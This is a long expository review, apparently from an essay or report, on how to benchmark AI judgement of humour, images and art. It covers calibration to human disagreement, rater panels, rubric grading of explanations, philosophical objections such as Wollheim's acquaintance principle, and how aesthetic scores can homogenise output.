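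Calibration tests can also favour the model that matches the spread of human judgements less closely. Kohli trained two versions of DeBERTa, a small language model, on inference items that 100 people had each judged. One version learned from the full split of judgements on each item, and the other learned from the majority label. The first matched human splits on new items better, with a divergence of 0.136 against 0.226, and their accuracy was about the same, at 78% and 77%. But the version trained on splits had a much worse error on the usual calibration test, 0.098 against 0.036. That test checks a model's confidence against the majority label, so it counts a model as "underconfident" if it reports 62% for an answer that exactly 62% of people chose.

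The table also shows a weakness of the Brier score. On a caption that splits readers 60/40, reporting 50% scores almost as well as reporting the true split, so a benchmark made up only of divisive captions would hardly penalise a model that reported 50% every time. On a caption that 95% of readers find funny, the penalty for reporting 50% is 0.25, compared with about 0.05 for reporting 95%. A benchmark of this kind therefore needs items that most readers agree on as well as divisive ones, and it helps to check separately whether the model can distinguish the two.

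When answers are points on a scale, small errors should be penalised less than large ones. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that did this with the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other by how far it must move. In one item, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four raters scored the reply's sarcasm from 1 to 6 and gave it 1, 1, 2 and 3. A model that put all its probability on 4 would be 2.25 away from their ratings, and one that put it all on 6 would be 4.25 away. Summing the absolute differences at each point on the scale would treat both predictions as equally bad.

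### How many raters a split needs

Four or five raters are too few to measure how readers' opinions divide. If 60% of all readers find a caption funny, a panel of five will still be unanimous about 9% of the time, and a model that reported the true 60% would differ from the panel's figure by 17 percentage points on average. The average difference falls to 9 points with 20 readers and 4 points with 100. Because of this sampling error, even a model that always reported the true percentage would not get a perfect score.

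How much the panel's sampling error matters depends on what the designer wants to know. With the Brier score, it adds the same expected amount to every model's score, so the better model should still score better over thousands of captions. Other measures are more sensitive to this error. For comparisons based on absolute error, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) puts the best number of raters per item for one content-safety dataset at 40 or 100, depending on how the calculation models raters' habits.

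Showing that a particular caption divides readers requires a large panel for that caption. Even a reliable average takes more people than many benchmarks use. *PainterBench* (2026), which tests how creatively language models draw, collects 12 creativity ratings per drawing for this purpose, and a distribution needs more ratings because it contains more detail than an average. At 100 readers each, 1,000 captions would take 100,000 judgements, compared with 3,000 for an answer key that requires three experts to agree.

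### How well models predict splits

Fifteen teams entered the competition that Leonardelli and colleagues ran in 2025, which included irony in online replies and sarcasm in conversation. The organisers' baseline predicted the most common distribution for every item. The best system, a language model with extra training on other datasets of human disagreement, reduced the baseline's error by 19% on irony and 36% on sarcasm. So disagreement about irony is partly predictable, but most of the error remained. Some of that error must come from the small panels, which had about five raters per item.

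A model that picks the majority answer more often does not necessarily predict the split in human judgements more accurately. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested two small models on sarcasm before training them for the task. Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B) was more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen3 (8B), at 53% against 49%, but its probabilities correlated less closely with the share of people giving each answer (0.20 against 0.34). Training on majority labels brought Qwen3 to 84% accuracy, with an average error of 22 points in the predicted share. Training that also rewarded it for matching the split cut the error to 15 points without reducing accuracy, which rose slightly to 86%.

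Ni and colleagues compared ordinary chat models with models that learn to reason by practising on problems with a single checkable answer. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it, and the chat models were built on the same foundations. The reasoning models came closer to the human split in 62% of comparisons on a random sample of items, but in only 18% on items where the minority was at least a third of the raters. Practice on problems with one right answer may teach a model to look for one in other tasks too. The items concerned hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies, and the models date from early 2025 or before, so the result may not hold for humour or for the reasoning models of late 2026.

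### Whose judgements?

A report that 60% of readers find a caption funny is incomplete unless it specifies which readers were asked. Suppose 80% of a magazine's subscribers find the caption funny but only 40% of other people do. A panel with equal numbers of each will produce a figure of 60%, while one with four subscribers for every non-subscriber will produce 72%, even though opinion within each group is the same. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting people through online platforms introduces biases of this kind. Majority keys have the same problem, but it is easier to forget when the result is a precise-looking percentage.

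A benchmark can ask a model to predict how a whole population splits, how a named group splits or how one person answers, and success at one of these does not imply success at the others. In the example, a model that reports 60% for everybody is right about the mixed population and wrong about both groups. Instead of using demographic groups, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree with one another. In the 2025 competition, the winning team gained a lot from seeing a rater's earlier answers and almost nothing from knowing the rater's age, gender or other background, though another team benefited from knowing raters' nationality and ethnicity.

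Predicting one person's answer is harder. On irony, the winning system got an individual rater's answer wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common answer. All the raters in the test were also in the training data, so the competition did not show how well a system would predict the answers of a new rater.

Research on photographs and paintings also tries to predict the taste of individual people. *Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging* (2026) separates how much an image divides the public from how far one user's taste departs from the public's. A test of personal taste should measure only that departure. Ryu and Yanaka (2026), in *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, noticed, however, that when researchers pool everyone's ratings, a system can raise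 its score just by learning who gives high marks and who gives low ones. They therefore score each person separately. A system sees 10 or 100 of a person's ratings and then has to rank 50 other images as that person would.

Ten ratings from one person fit far too many possible tastes. *Undertone* (Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim, September 2026) reduces the possibilities by learning from other people first. Six small open multimodal models rate every image, and the method records the probability each model gives to every possible score, along with part of the model's internal state. For each of several hundred other raters, it then fits a set of weights that predicts the rater's scores from these numbers. The average of the weights represents the crowd's taste, and their spread shows how people usually differ from it. The estimate for a new rater starts at the average, and each rating moves it,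 mostly in directions in which other people are known to differ.

The results are rank correlations, where 1 means that the method put a person's images in exactly the right order and 0 means no relation:

| What the method learns from | Photographs | Artworks |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's ratings only | 0.640 | 0.421 |
| Other people's and 10 of the person's own | 0.648 | 0.532 |
| Other people's and 100 of the person's own | 0.676 | 0.627 |
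| 10 of the person's own only | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| 100 of the person's own only | 0.606 | 0.554 |

On photographs, most of the apparent success at predicting personal taste comes from knowing average taste. The method reaches a correlation of 0.640 before seeing any of the person's ratings, and ten ratings add almost nothing. People disagree more about artworks, and there the person's own ratings improve predictions substantially. A benchmark for personal taste should therefore report how much a system improves on the crowd's average, since the raw correlation mostly reflects how conventional the raters are. The method is also least accurate for people with unusual taste, as Jadhav and colleagues acknowledge, because it pulls every prediction towards majority taste. For the 50 raters who agreed least with the crowd, the correlation with 100 ratings was only 0.524.

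### Popular answers with bad reasons

A perfect prediction of what people think includes their mistakes. If 30% of readers believed that the speaker in the cartoon with the giant mugs wanted beef, a model would score best by giving that reading a probability of 30%. Its score would not show whether it could tell that the reading ignores the mugs. Ying and colleagues say that models should not reproduce some human errors, such as racial prejudice, but leave open which ones they should.

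A designer can remove some mistakes before computing the split. Leonardelli and colleagues describe an inference dataset for which four raters explained their labels and then judged whether each explanation, including their own, was valid. A label is probably an error if nobody defends it on reflection, and probably real variation if other raters accept it. Removing the errors brings the split closer to a spread of *reasonable* judgements, but this requires collecting raters' reasons as well as their labels.

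Labels can also stay the same while the reasons change. Raters in the study by Riedler and colleagues first judged the statements against captions, then against the photographs. The researchers compared 850 pairs of explanations, each pair from one person about one statement. In 157 pairs, the person kept the same label but gave a different reason. A score based on the spread of labels would show no change for those 157 pairs.

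## The case for grading the reasons instead of the verdict

Two people who both call a caption funny may be laughing at different jokes, and one of them may have misunderstood the cartoon. Neither an answer key nor a predicted split of opinion can reveal this, because both cover only verdicts. Hershcovich and colleagues would instead ask a model for a reading and its reasons, and have scholars grade how well the reasons support the reading. The scholars don't have to agree with the reading. Someone who thinks the "new Jerusalem" passage in Blixen's story is mainly comic can still recognise a careful argument that it is about death.

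Grading the reasons would avoid two problems. An answer key has to leave out items that divide experts, and scoring a model on how well it predicts the split in opinion rewards popular mistakes. Grading the reasons requires experts to agree only on whether an argument fits the work. A rare reading can then get a higher mark than a common one if it is better argued. A critic can show a reader that he misread a line of a poem even if, as Kant thought, no critic could argue him into liking it.

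People also usually want reasons. For example, a multiple-choice answer with no explanation is of little use to a student who asks what a line contributes to a poem.

### Errors, support and plausibility

In their September 2026 proposal, Hershcovich and colleagues ask scholars to judge three things separately. The first is whether the answer contains identifiable errors, such as invented evidence or a remark attributed to the wrong speaker. The second is support, meaning how well the answer connects accurate evidence to its reading and how it treats alternative readings. They draw on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who distinguished a claim from the evidence for it and from the *warrant*, the reason the evidence supports the claim. The third is how plausible the scholar finds the reading itself. Plausibility is a matter of degree, and several readings of one passage can be highly plausible.

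An answer about the Blixen passage can do well on one judgement and badly on another. After comparing Madam Bæk's arrival in Copenhagen to entering the new Jerusalem, the narrator describes ordinary streets, with none of the gold and precious stones that the Book of Revelation promises. An answer claiming that the narrator paves Copenhagen with gold would contain an error. An answer that connected Jerusalem with death but never mentioned Madam Bæk's failing health would be accurate but poorly supported, because it would give no reason to apply the image to her. A good answer would supply that reason, and would also account for the fact that the narrator, not Madam Bæk, makes the comparison, and that Madam Bæk accepts the city as she finds it. A reading in which she is disappointed that Copenhagen falls short of heaven would score badly, because the story contradicts it.

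Suppose two scholars grade a well-argued answer in favour of the reading about death. Their marks (invented for this example) might look like this:

| | Errors | Support, out of 5 | Plausibility of the death reading | Plausibility of the comic reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholar A | none | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Scholar B | none | 4 | 2 | 5 |

These two graders would count as disagreeing if a designer had asked them only which reading is right, but they give the answer the same mark for support.

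Scholars mark the plausibility of each reading separately because both can be true. If they had to divide 100% between the two, a 50/50 answer could come from a scholar who thought the passage was fully about death and fully comic, or from one who thought only one reading could be right and had no idea which. Hershcovich and colleagues therefore reserve probabilities for readings that exclude each other. They would also keep every scholar's marks and explanations instead of averaging them.

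All this is still a proposal. Hershcovich and colleagues report no experiment, and they say that the reliability of such grading needs empirical testing.

### A rubric for jokes

Asking scholars to grade every answer is expensive. A *rubric*, a written list of criteria or elements for grading a free-form answer, can make grading quicker and let a machine do it. Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* with a benchmark called HumorBench, which has about 300 captioned cartoons from the *New Yorker* contest and the website Cartoonstock. A model reads a description of the cartoon and explains the joke in under 200 words.

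For each cartoon, Narad and colleagues listed one to three elements that any correct explanation must include. In one drawing, woodland animals watch a man in a suit speak at a podium, and the caption is "As a weasel, I need your vote." The two elements are that people insult politicians by calling them weasels and that the word also means the animal. GPT-4o checks the explanation for each element, and the tested model's score is the share of elements it covers. Nobody has to decide whether the joke is funny. The researchers avoided multiple choice because the options can give away the punchline and because competent readers explain the same joke in different ways.

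The researchers began with 655 elements. They had GPT-4o grade sample explanations ten times each, and they rewrote or dropped the elements it graded inconsistently, which left 499. This procedure selects elements that a machine can grade consistently, but readers might not accept them. A former chief cartoon editor of *The New Yorker* also looked at 30 elements and approved them all. That is reassuring, but a sample of 30 could easily miss a fault that affects one element in twenty.

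OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 87.5%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 each scored about 80%. Scores were bound to be low on the 100 elements that models missed most often, where o3 scored 60%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 54% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52%. Narad and colleagues' online leaderboard is dated July 2025, so it predates the leading models of late 2026, which may have closed much of the gap.

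Narad and colleagues' figures suggest that GPT-4o, their grader, marked models down on balance, although they describe their scores as upper bounds because they consider it lenient. When people judged 300 explanations, GPT-4o agreed with them on 92%. It wrongly passed about 15% of the explanations that lacked the element and wrongly failed about 7% of those that contained it. Because most explanations did contain it, these rates amount to roughly 8 wrong passes and 16 wrong fails. If the same rates apply to o3, its true score was about 92%. These rates inflate a score only when the true score is below about 69%, so the scores on the hardest elements are probably a little too high.

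Training in reasoning seems to help models explain jokes. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 72.2% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying architecture but no reasoning training. But Ni and colleagues found that reasoning models were worse than ordinary ones at predicting how people split on the most divisive items. Those items weren't cartoons, so the contrast is only suggestive, but explaining a joke and predicting how an audience will divide over it may well be different skills.

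### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

If models nearly always had good reasons for correct verdicts, grading the verdicts would be enough. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a way to check this in *AUV-BENCH*. Much as Abbott and Trabue had spoiled poems, they damaged web pages on purpose, for example by changing the size of one heading in a matching set or upsetting the even spacing between boxes. A model saw the clean page and the damaged one and had to say which was damaged, name the kind of fault (typography, layout, spacing, consistency of style or colour) and mark where it was. In a further task, the model received the page's code and its own diagnosis and tried to repair the damage.

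Because the researchers had planted the faults, the diagnosis has a definite right answer. The overall appearance of the pages does not. When professional designers rated the undamaged pages from 1 to 5, Krippendorff's alpha was only between 0.33 and 0.43. These are the September 2026 results for the leading models on 660 damaged pages:

| Model | Picks the damaged page | Whole diagnosis correct | Repair succeeds |
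|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 24.7% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 19.4% | 65.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 83.8% | 15.2% | 57.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 81.2% | 2.9% | 70.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 79.6% | 4.1% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 79.5% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 60.8% | 0.9% | 34.2% |

Judged by their verdicts, Kimi-K3 and Grok 4.6 are nearly equal. Kimi-K3 completed the diagnosis five times as often.

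The diagnosis test is very strict, however, because a model had to find every fault and mark each region closely enough, with no false alarms. About half the pages had between two and six faults. Some failures must come from marking regions inaccurately, not from misunderstanding the design. The main results also include no human designers, who might fail often too. Claude Opus 5's score of 24.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how much it understands. The evidence that verdicts hide large differences between models is stronger.

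A correct diagnosis also helped models make repairs. Deng and colleagues compared three models' repairs with and without the model's own diagnosis. When a model had named the right kinds of fault, the diagnosis raised its success rate by 9 to 24 percentage points. When Kimi-K3 had named the wrong kinds, its diagnosis lowered its success rate by 17.5 points. Yet models also repaired many pages that they had misdiagnosed, apparently by spotting irregularities in the code. Qwen3.7-Plus repaired 34.2% of pages with a screenshot and 33.2% without one. A successful repair, like a correct verdict, therefore doesn't prove that a model saw what was wrong.

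Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *AesCanvas*, found a similar gap with paintings, photographs and digital images. They tested whether models could write a critique of an image and whether they could tell if it suited a stated purpose. A model can praise the cut and fabric of a mourning dress and then approve it as festive evening wear. Some small models that other researchers had trained for aesthetics wrote critiques about as close to the reference texts as those of general models, but none of them answered even 30% of the 301 suitability questions correctly. Claude Opus 5 answered 92% correctly.

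Answering "no" every time would have been right on 62% of the yes-or-no questions, and tossing a coin on about half. The specialists did so badly partly because they approved attractive images that didn't fit the purpose. They answered "yes" to between 59% and 77% of the questions, when "yes" was correct for only 38%. The scoring also counted answers in the wrong format as wrong, so the scores may make the specialists' judgement look worse than it was.

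On 100 of the cases, people also checked whether the model had identified the decisive visual detail and explained why it mattered. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right answer 83 times, 79 of them with the right reason. GPT-5.2 gave 65 right answers, 55 with the right reason, and ArtiMuse, one of the specialists, gave 21, 3 with the right reason. On this task, a correct verdict was fairly good evidence that a strong model had the right reason, but nearly worthless as evidence for a weak one. In web design, even the strongest model often gave an incomplete or wrong diagnosis, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

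### Why similar wording is a poor test of reasons

Measuring how closely an explanation resembles an expert's is an easy but poor way to grade it, because two good critics may notice different things. Hu and colleagues trained a version of the open model Qwen3-VL on their own collection of critiques. Its critiques shared more wording with the reference texts than those of any other model they tested, scoring 12.2 on a standard measure of overlap, compared with 2.8 for GPT-5.2. But two human raters gave its critiques a lower average score, 2.5 compared with 3.9 for GPT-5.2's. In *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs*, a survey of research on visual humour, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider overlap measures insufficient when several explanations are plausible. They prefer checking whether a model identifies the relevant cues, names the right comic mechanism and stays consistent with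 the evidence.

The same problem affects the best-known figure from *CARTBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on Chinese art. Models wrote expert-style appreciations of 86 artworks, covering each work's background, content, artistic features and overall merit. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 0.261 for similarity to an expert's text, about 37% of the human writers' 0.698. But people who write independently about a painting seldom use such similar wording, so the human writers may have shared sources or conventions that the models had no reason to follow.

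Three experts also directly graded appreciations written by three models, on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B about 3.6 for grounding its interpretation in evidence and 3.7 for depth of insight, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got 3.2 and 3.3. The experts didn't grade any human-written texts this way, so the gap between models and humans on this measure is unknown and could be much smaller than the 37% figure suggests.

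### Do experts agree about support?

Grading reasons has an advantage over grading verdicts only if experts agree more about how well a verdict is supported than about the verdict itself. Another task in *CARTBENCH* is fairly similar to Hershcovich and colleagues' scheme. Models wrote new interpretations of 25 famous works. The three experts, two graduate students and a professor at an art school, first rejected any interpretation that misread the work, contradicted accepted art history or invented facts. They then graded the rest on criteria including novelty and the use of evidence.

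The share of interpretations that passed the first stage ranged from 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 88% for Qwen3-VL-235B. Those that passed averaged 3.6 to 3.7 on the main criteria, whichever model had written them, so most of the difference between models came from errors rather than from how well they argued. For some models, the experts agreed only moderately on which interpretations to reject, even though errors ought to be easier to agree on than the quality of an argument. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure similar to alpha, ranged from 0.42 to 0.71.

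Agreement about evidence was no better. For the appreciations of the 86 artworks, the reliability of the three experts' average mark for evidence was 0.64, where 1 would mean the average contained no noise. Deng and colleagues report the same figure for the average of three designers' ratings of how web pages looked. The subjects and exact formulas differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that experts find it easier to agree on evidence than on taste. A proper test, which neither benchmark ran, would have the same scholars mark both the support for an answer and the plausibility of its reading, as in the Blixen table.

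### Is a rubric just a smaller answer key?

Critics can object that a rubric is an answer key split into parts, and for HumorBench this is largely true. GPT-4o checks whether an explanation contains the points the researchers expected, not whether the model has argued for them, so an explanation that fits the cartoon in a way they didn't think of will fail.

Some of the hardest elements illustrate the danger. In one cartoon, a distressed elf sits at a laptop and says, "It's from Santa, and it goes way, way beyond jolly." The rubric requires models to explain that Santa is a boss making an inappropriate advance to an employee, and no model passed. But the caption doesn't include the message, and a reader could reasonably imagine that Santa was drunk or raving. In another cartoon, a man at dinner has an outline of his companion on his enormous forehead. She calls it "a lovely gesture" but wants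 them to see other people. The rubric requires models to identify the outline as a tattoo, and only 20% passed. A model that said he literally had her on his mind would fail, although that reading suits the drawing.

One reply is that small pieces are easier to defend than a whole verdict. Nobody disputes that "weasel" has two meanings, and a critic can challenge the tattoo without rejecting the rest of the benchmark. Where most models fail, designers could also have people review the failed explanations and add any good interpretations they find.

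A better reply is to write a rubric that lists standards instead of expected contents. A grader would ask whether the evidence is accurate and whether the answer explains how it supports the reading. The man with his companion on his mind could then do well. Hershcovich and colleagues want graders to treat unexpected readings this way, and would use several expert readings as guides but not as a complete list. Grading this way gives up most of the convenience of a rubric. A program can match a letter and GPT-4o can look for a pun on "weasel", but deciding whether an unfamiliar argument works takes someone who knows the subject. KRISTEVA, the close-reading benchmark by Sui and colleagues, avoided the need for such a grader only by giving models a set of claims to choose from.

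Rubrics also tend to reward thoroughness. Narad and colleagues told GPT-4o not to penalise extra detail, so an explanation of the giant mugs that mentioned the milk, the polite tone and a craving for beef could get full marks, though anyone who offered all three as equally good would not have understood the joke. The 200-word limit restrains this kind of guessing, but GPT-4o also graded up to 1,000 tokens of working from DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Microsoft's Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, so these models might have received credit for ideas that they considered and dropped. This weakens the evidence that training on science and mathematics alone improves the explanation of jokes, because that evidence comes mainly from these two models.

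Hershcovich and colleagues warn that a rigid template can reward "compliance and verbosity". They judge errors separately, which partly remedies this because a long answer has more chances to get something wrong. A designer could also ask for the single best reading and set the same length limit for every model.

A more serious objection is that the stated reason may not have produced the verdict. A model might reject an image on superficial grounds and then write a respectable justification. Hu and colleagues tested something close to this with 36 pairs of images. In each pair, they changed the decisive detail so that the right answer went from "no" to "yes", while keeping the rest of the picture as similar as they could. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly changed its answer in only 10 pairs, although it had named the decisive detail in 79 cases out of 100. GPT-5.2 did so in 13 pairs. The sample is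 small, and an edited image may give a model other grounds for saying no. Still, naming the right detail evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will change its verdict when that detail changes.

A model may reach its verdict first and find reasons afterwards, and whether this matters depends on the use. A student reading about "The Supper at Elsinore" needs a sound argument, and one the model found afterwards can be just as sound. Human critics probably rationalise too. But an editor who lets a model sort a thousand captions unsupervised relies on its verdicts, and good explanations in a test are weak evidence of what determines those verdicts. To find out, a test designer has to change the evidence and check whether the verdict changes with it, as Hu and colleagues did.

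Hershcovich and colleagues suggest a related test in which a scholar challenges the model's reading. The model should revise its reading if the scholar shows that a piece of evidence was mistaken, but keep it if the scholar merely disagrees. A model that abandoned a sound reading of Madam Bæk's arrival as soon as the scholar disagreed would fail, however well it had first argued for that reading.

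## The case against giving taste a score

Some sceptics think a model that matches people's verdicts on captions or photographs is predicting those verdicts without having taste itself, just as someone without an ear for music can learn to predict hit songs by studying the charts. Others object that any standard of taste favours some people over others, or that a published score makes new work more alike. These objections are independent and call for different replies.

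### Judging a work without experiencing it

The philosopher Richard Wollheim stated the idea behind the hit-song example in 1980 as the *acquaintance principle*. Judgements of aesthetic value, he wrote, "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects", and one person can pass them on to another only "within very narrow limits". A friend's word that a painting is beautiful is a good reason to go and see it but, on Wollheim's view, not enough reason to judge it beautiful oneself.

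The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) traces this view to Kant and describes a long dispute about it. A strict reading of the acquaintance principle would forbid judging a painting from a good photograph. The principle also fits conceptual art badly, since a description may convey everything that matters about some works. Sauchelli's *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* (2023) argues that such cases do not refute the principle, but Tooming (2026) calls its interpretation "highly contentious".

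GPT-4 had only a written description of the *New Yorker* cartoons, so it fails Wollheim's requirement that a judge experience the work first-hand. A multimodal model takes in the image itself, but whether that counts as experiencing it is an open question that benchmark scores can't settle. If it doesn't count, the model is inferring a verdict from patterns in other people's verdicts, which the principle also rules out. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026), 30 participants judged that AI systems had predicted their image ratings better than other people had. Wollheim could accept that result but deny that predicting ratings has anything to do with taste.

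The designer and writer Celine Nguyen gives a more personal version of the argument in *Why We Like Things*, an August 2026 essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. She orders cardamom pastries at cafés because a former girlfriend, who grew up speaking Swedish at home, used to bake them. A model could predict the order without having anything like the memories behind it. But she admits that her training as a designer resembled a model's, because she looked at a huge number of images and then received feedback on her work. She makes a better case that taste matters to people for reasons a score omits than that models cannot learn the patterns in taste.

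The acquaintance principle limits what a score means, but an accurate prediction can still be useful. An editor with a thousand captions to sort may not care whether the model experienced any of them. The philosopher Robert Hopkins offers a weaker requirement, that a person is entitled to an aesthetic belief only if they grasp the grounds for it. Grading reasons, as Hershcovich and colleagues propose, would test for something close to this, although a follower of Wollheim could reply that nobody fully grasps why a painting is harmonious without seeing it.

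### Whose preferences become the standard

A designer who wants only accurate predictions still has to decide whose preferences to predict. In *Correct for Whom?*, Goree, Khoo and Crandall (2023) argue that no choice is neutral. They draw on feminist philosophers who noticed that supposedly universal standards of beauty tended to reflect the society that produced them. Edmund Burke, for example, thought light skin was naturally more beautiful than dark skin. Goree and colleagues see a similar risk in datasets that average many people's ratings and treat the result as a photograph's quality. They trace this approach to Kant, though he denied that votes could prove a judgement of taste.

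To test the idea, they collected new judgements on photographs from AADB, a dataset of 9,958 photographs that online workers had already scored for aesthetic quality. In late 2021 and early 2022, 165 people in the United States, mostly from a university mailing list, each saw 100 pairs. For each pair, participants chose the photograph they enjoyed more, or said they enjoyed both, enjoyed neither or found the two too different to compare. Twenty pairs were the same for everyone and the other 80 were unique to each person. The new dataset covers 16,548 pairs.

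The researchers then checked whether the old scores predicted the new choices. They treated a score difference above a set threshold as a prediction that the person would prefer the higher-scoring photograph, and any smaller difference as a prediction of no preference. These predictions were right 42.7% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing evenly among the three outcomes. For individuals, accuracy ranged from 28.75% to 57.5%. Goree and colleagues concluded that the old scores represent some people's tastes significantly better than others'.

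That range is weak evidence because each person's figure comes from only 80 pairs. Even if the old scores had matched everyone's preferences equally well, chance alone would have spread 165 people's results from roughly 28% to 57%, almost exactly the range observed. The low average also has other possible causes. For example, the online workers had rated "aesthetic" quality, while the new participants said what they enjoyed, and someone may enjoy a photograph of a dog even if it has little aesthetic quality.

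Their test of a personalised model is more convincing. They took a model that predicts general appeal and adjusted it to each person using the 20 shared pairs. Average accuracy on the other 80 pairs hardly changed, but the standard deviation in accuracy between people rose from 6.5 to 12.9 percentage points, while chance alone would produce about 5.5. The adjustment evidently made predictions better for some people and worse for others, which a benchmark that reported only the average would not have shown.

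It was also hard to predict whose judgements would match the old scores. Demographic differences, features such as colour harmony, and the content of the photographs together explained only 2.3% of the mismatches, and no demographic factor was statistically significant. But Chen, Strafforello and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches* that education was the main factor in aesthetic differences. A sample recruited largely through a university may have varied too little in education to show this.

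Goree and colleagues advise against using benchmark datasets to evaluate personalised models of taste, because a system that handles the differences within one group of raters may fail on another group whose members differ in other ways. They recommend studying specific populations without claiming to have built a general model of preference. They also worry about what they call the "computational construction of taste", in which arbitrary choices about how to collect ratings determine which preferences count as legitimate. A study of a specific population can still produce a score, but their evidence counts against claiming that the score holds for everyone.

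### When the score becomes the goal

In image generation, a measure of taste can affect what it measures. Developers use a program, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, both to choose training images for generators such as Stable Diffusion and to grade the images that generators produce. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that, across about 330,000 images from two art datasets, the predictor gave its highest scores to realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits by western and Japanese artists. A generator trained on images the predictor selected will probably produce more like them, and the predictor will then score those highly too. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) cites an argument that similar programs penalise deliberately unattractive images even when the user asked for one.

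The essayist Gwern makes a similar case about writing in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, which discusses the models of 2024. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, and Gwern thinks this pushes them towards the lowest common denominator. Suppose 60% of readers like a mild pun about the giant mugs and 10% love a much stranger caption. A model trained to please as many readers as possible will write the pun. If an editor asks it for ten captions, it may write ten versions of the pun, and a benchmark that grades captions one at a time will give each a good score without detecting the repetition.

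People can also let a score replace their own values, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (not the *Asterisk* essayist) calls "value capture". According to the podcast *99% Invisible*, he came to assume that success in philosophy meant climbing the rankings, and grew so bored with what he was writing that he nearly quit.

Celine Nguyen thinks universal agreement about taste would be a loss, because there would be "nothing left to discuss". She describes the fiction editor Gordon Lish, who cut most of Raymond Carver's stories to half their intended length and helped make Carver famous as a minimalist. Lish imposed such a uniform style on his writers that a critic complained of a "School of Gordon Lish". But he did this without a scoring system, relying on confidence in his own taste and the power to enforce it.

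Scores plausibly encourage sameness, but there is little evidence of how much. Gwern's evidence is observational. The predictor's ratings show which art it rates highly, but measuring its effect on generated art would require comparing generators trained with and without it.

### Testing what a model makes

Gwern proposes benchmarks that penalise repetition. In one test, a model lists words by free association, and the score depends on how many different words it produces and how soon it repeats one. In another, it expands a summary into a story, summarises the story, expands the new summary and so on. The score is the number of rounds before two successive stories are identical. In a third, the model must write a story as different as possible from a list of examples.

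All of these tests can run automatically, but a model that produced random words would score very well on the first. Some of Gwern's other tests therefore use a *judge model*, a language model that rates outputs in place of people, to check that the writing is still acceptable. Those tests then rely on a judgement of quality, which they were meant to avoid.

*LaughBench*, described on the forum LessWrong, tests whether a model can write a new joke that makes the benchmark's creator laugh. None of the models tested has succeeded, though GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable occasionally got a smile. The results don't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. The creator argues that laughter is fairly objective, since people can talk themselves into admiring a bad poem but either laugh at a joke or don't. The test meets Wollheim's requirement, because a person hears the joke and responds to it. But it measures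 only one person's sense of humour, and that person knows a machine wrote the jokes. A commenter found models funnier when they slipped a witty line into ordinary writing than when asked for a joke.

A larger audience can give a different result. *Can AI Make Us Laugh?* (Toplyn and Amir, 2025) found that jokes from an AI tool called Witscript drew as much laughter as a professional's. But Witscript is a specialised tool, and its own maker tested it. Toplyn, a former late-night comedy writer, built it using the lessons he had taught human students, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Making people laugh is also a different skill from recognising which of two captions is funnier.

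*The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) also had people judge model outputs, but it used professionals and preserved their disagreements. Twenty-eight designers and other creative workers made about 15,000 judgements of advertising images, brand images, product videos, web pages and desktop apps. They compared outputs in pairs, rated each for usability, visual appeal and how well it followed the prompt, and explained their choices. The prompts covered each kind of project from early ideas through a mockup to final refinements.

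The professionals agreed more about whether an output followed the prompt than about its visual appeal. One thought an advertisement by the image model Flux 2 Pro was "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap. Agreement also changed between the early ideas stage and the refinement stage. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), it rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for advertising images, as raters paid more attention to details they could check, such as typography. For web landing pages, it fell from 0.48 to 0.33. All four models made working pages by the last stage, so raters chose according to taste.

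A single ranking would hide changes in which model leads from one stage of work to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 won 80% of its landing-page comparisons at the ideas stage, but Gemini 3.1 Pro led at the mockup stage. Gemini 3 Pro Image led at every stage for brand images in Hopkins and colleagues' own figures, which contradicts their claim that no model did so in any field. With about five raters per field, small differences between models may also be due to chance.

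One recommendation is that models be reliable where professionals agree and easy to steer where they disagree. Steering can be scored too, since a designer can say whether the model made the change they asked for. Google's video model Veo 3.1 scored 3.84 out of 5 for following prompts at the ideas stage but only 2.78 at refinement, where raters complained that it added new elements.

### Judging a choice by its results

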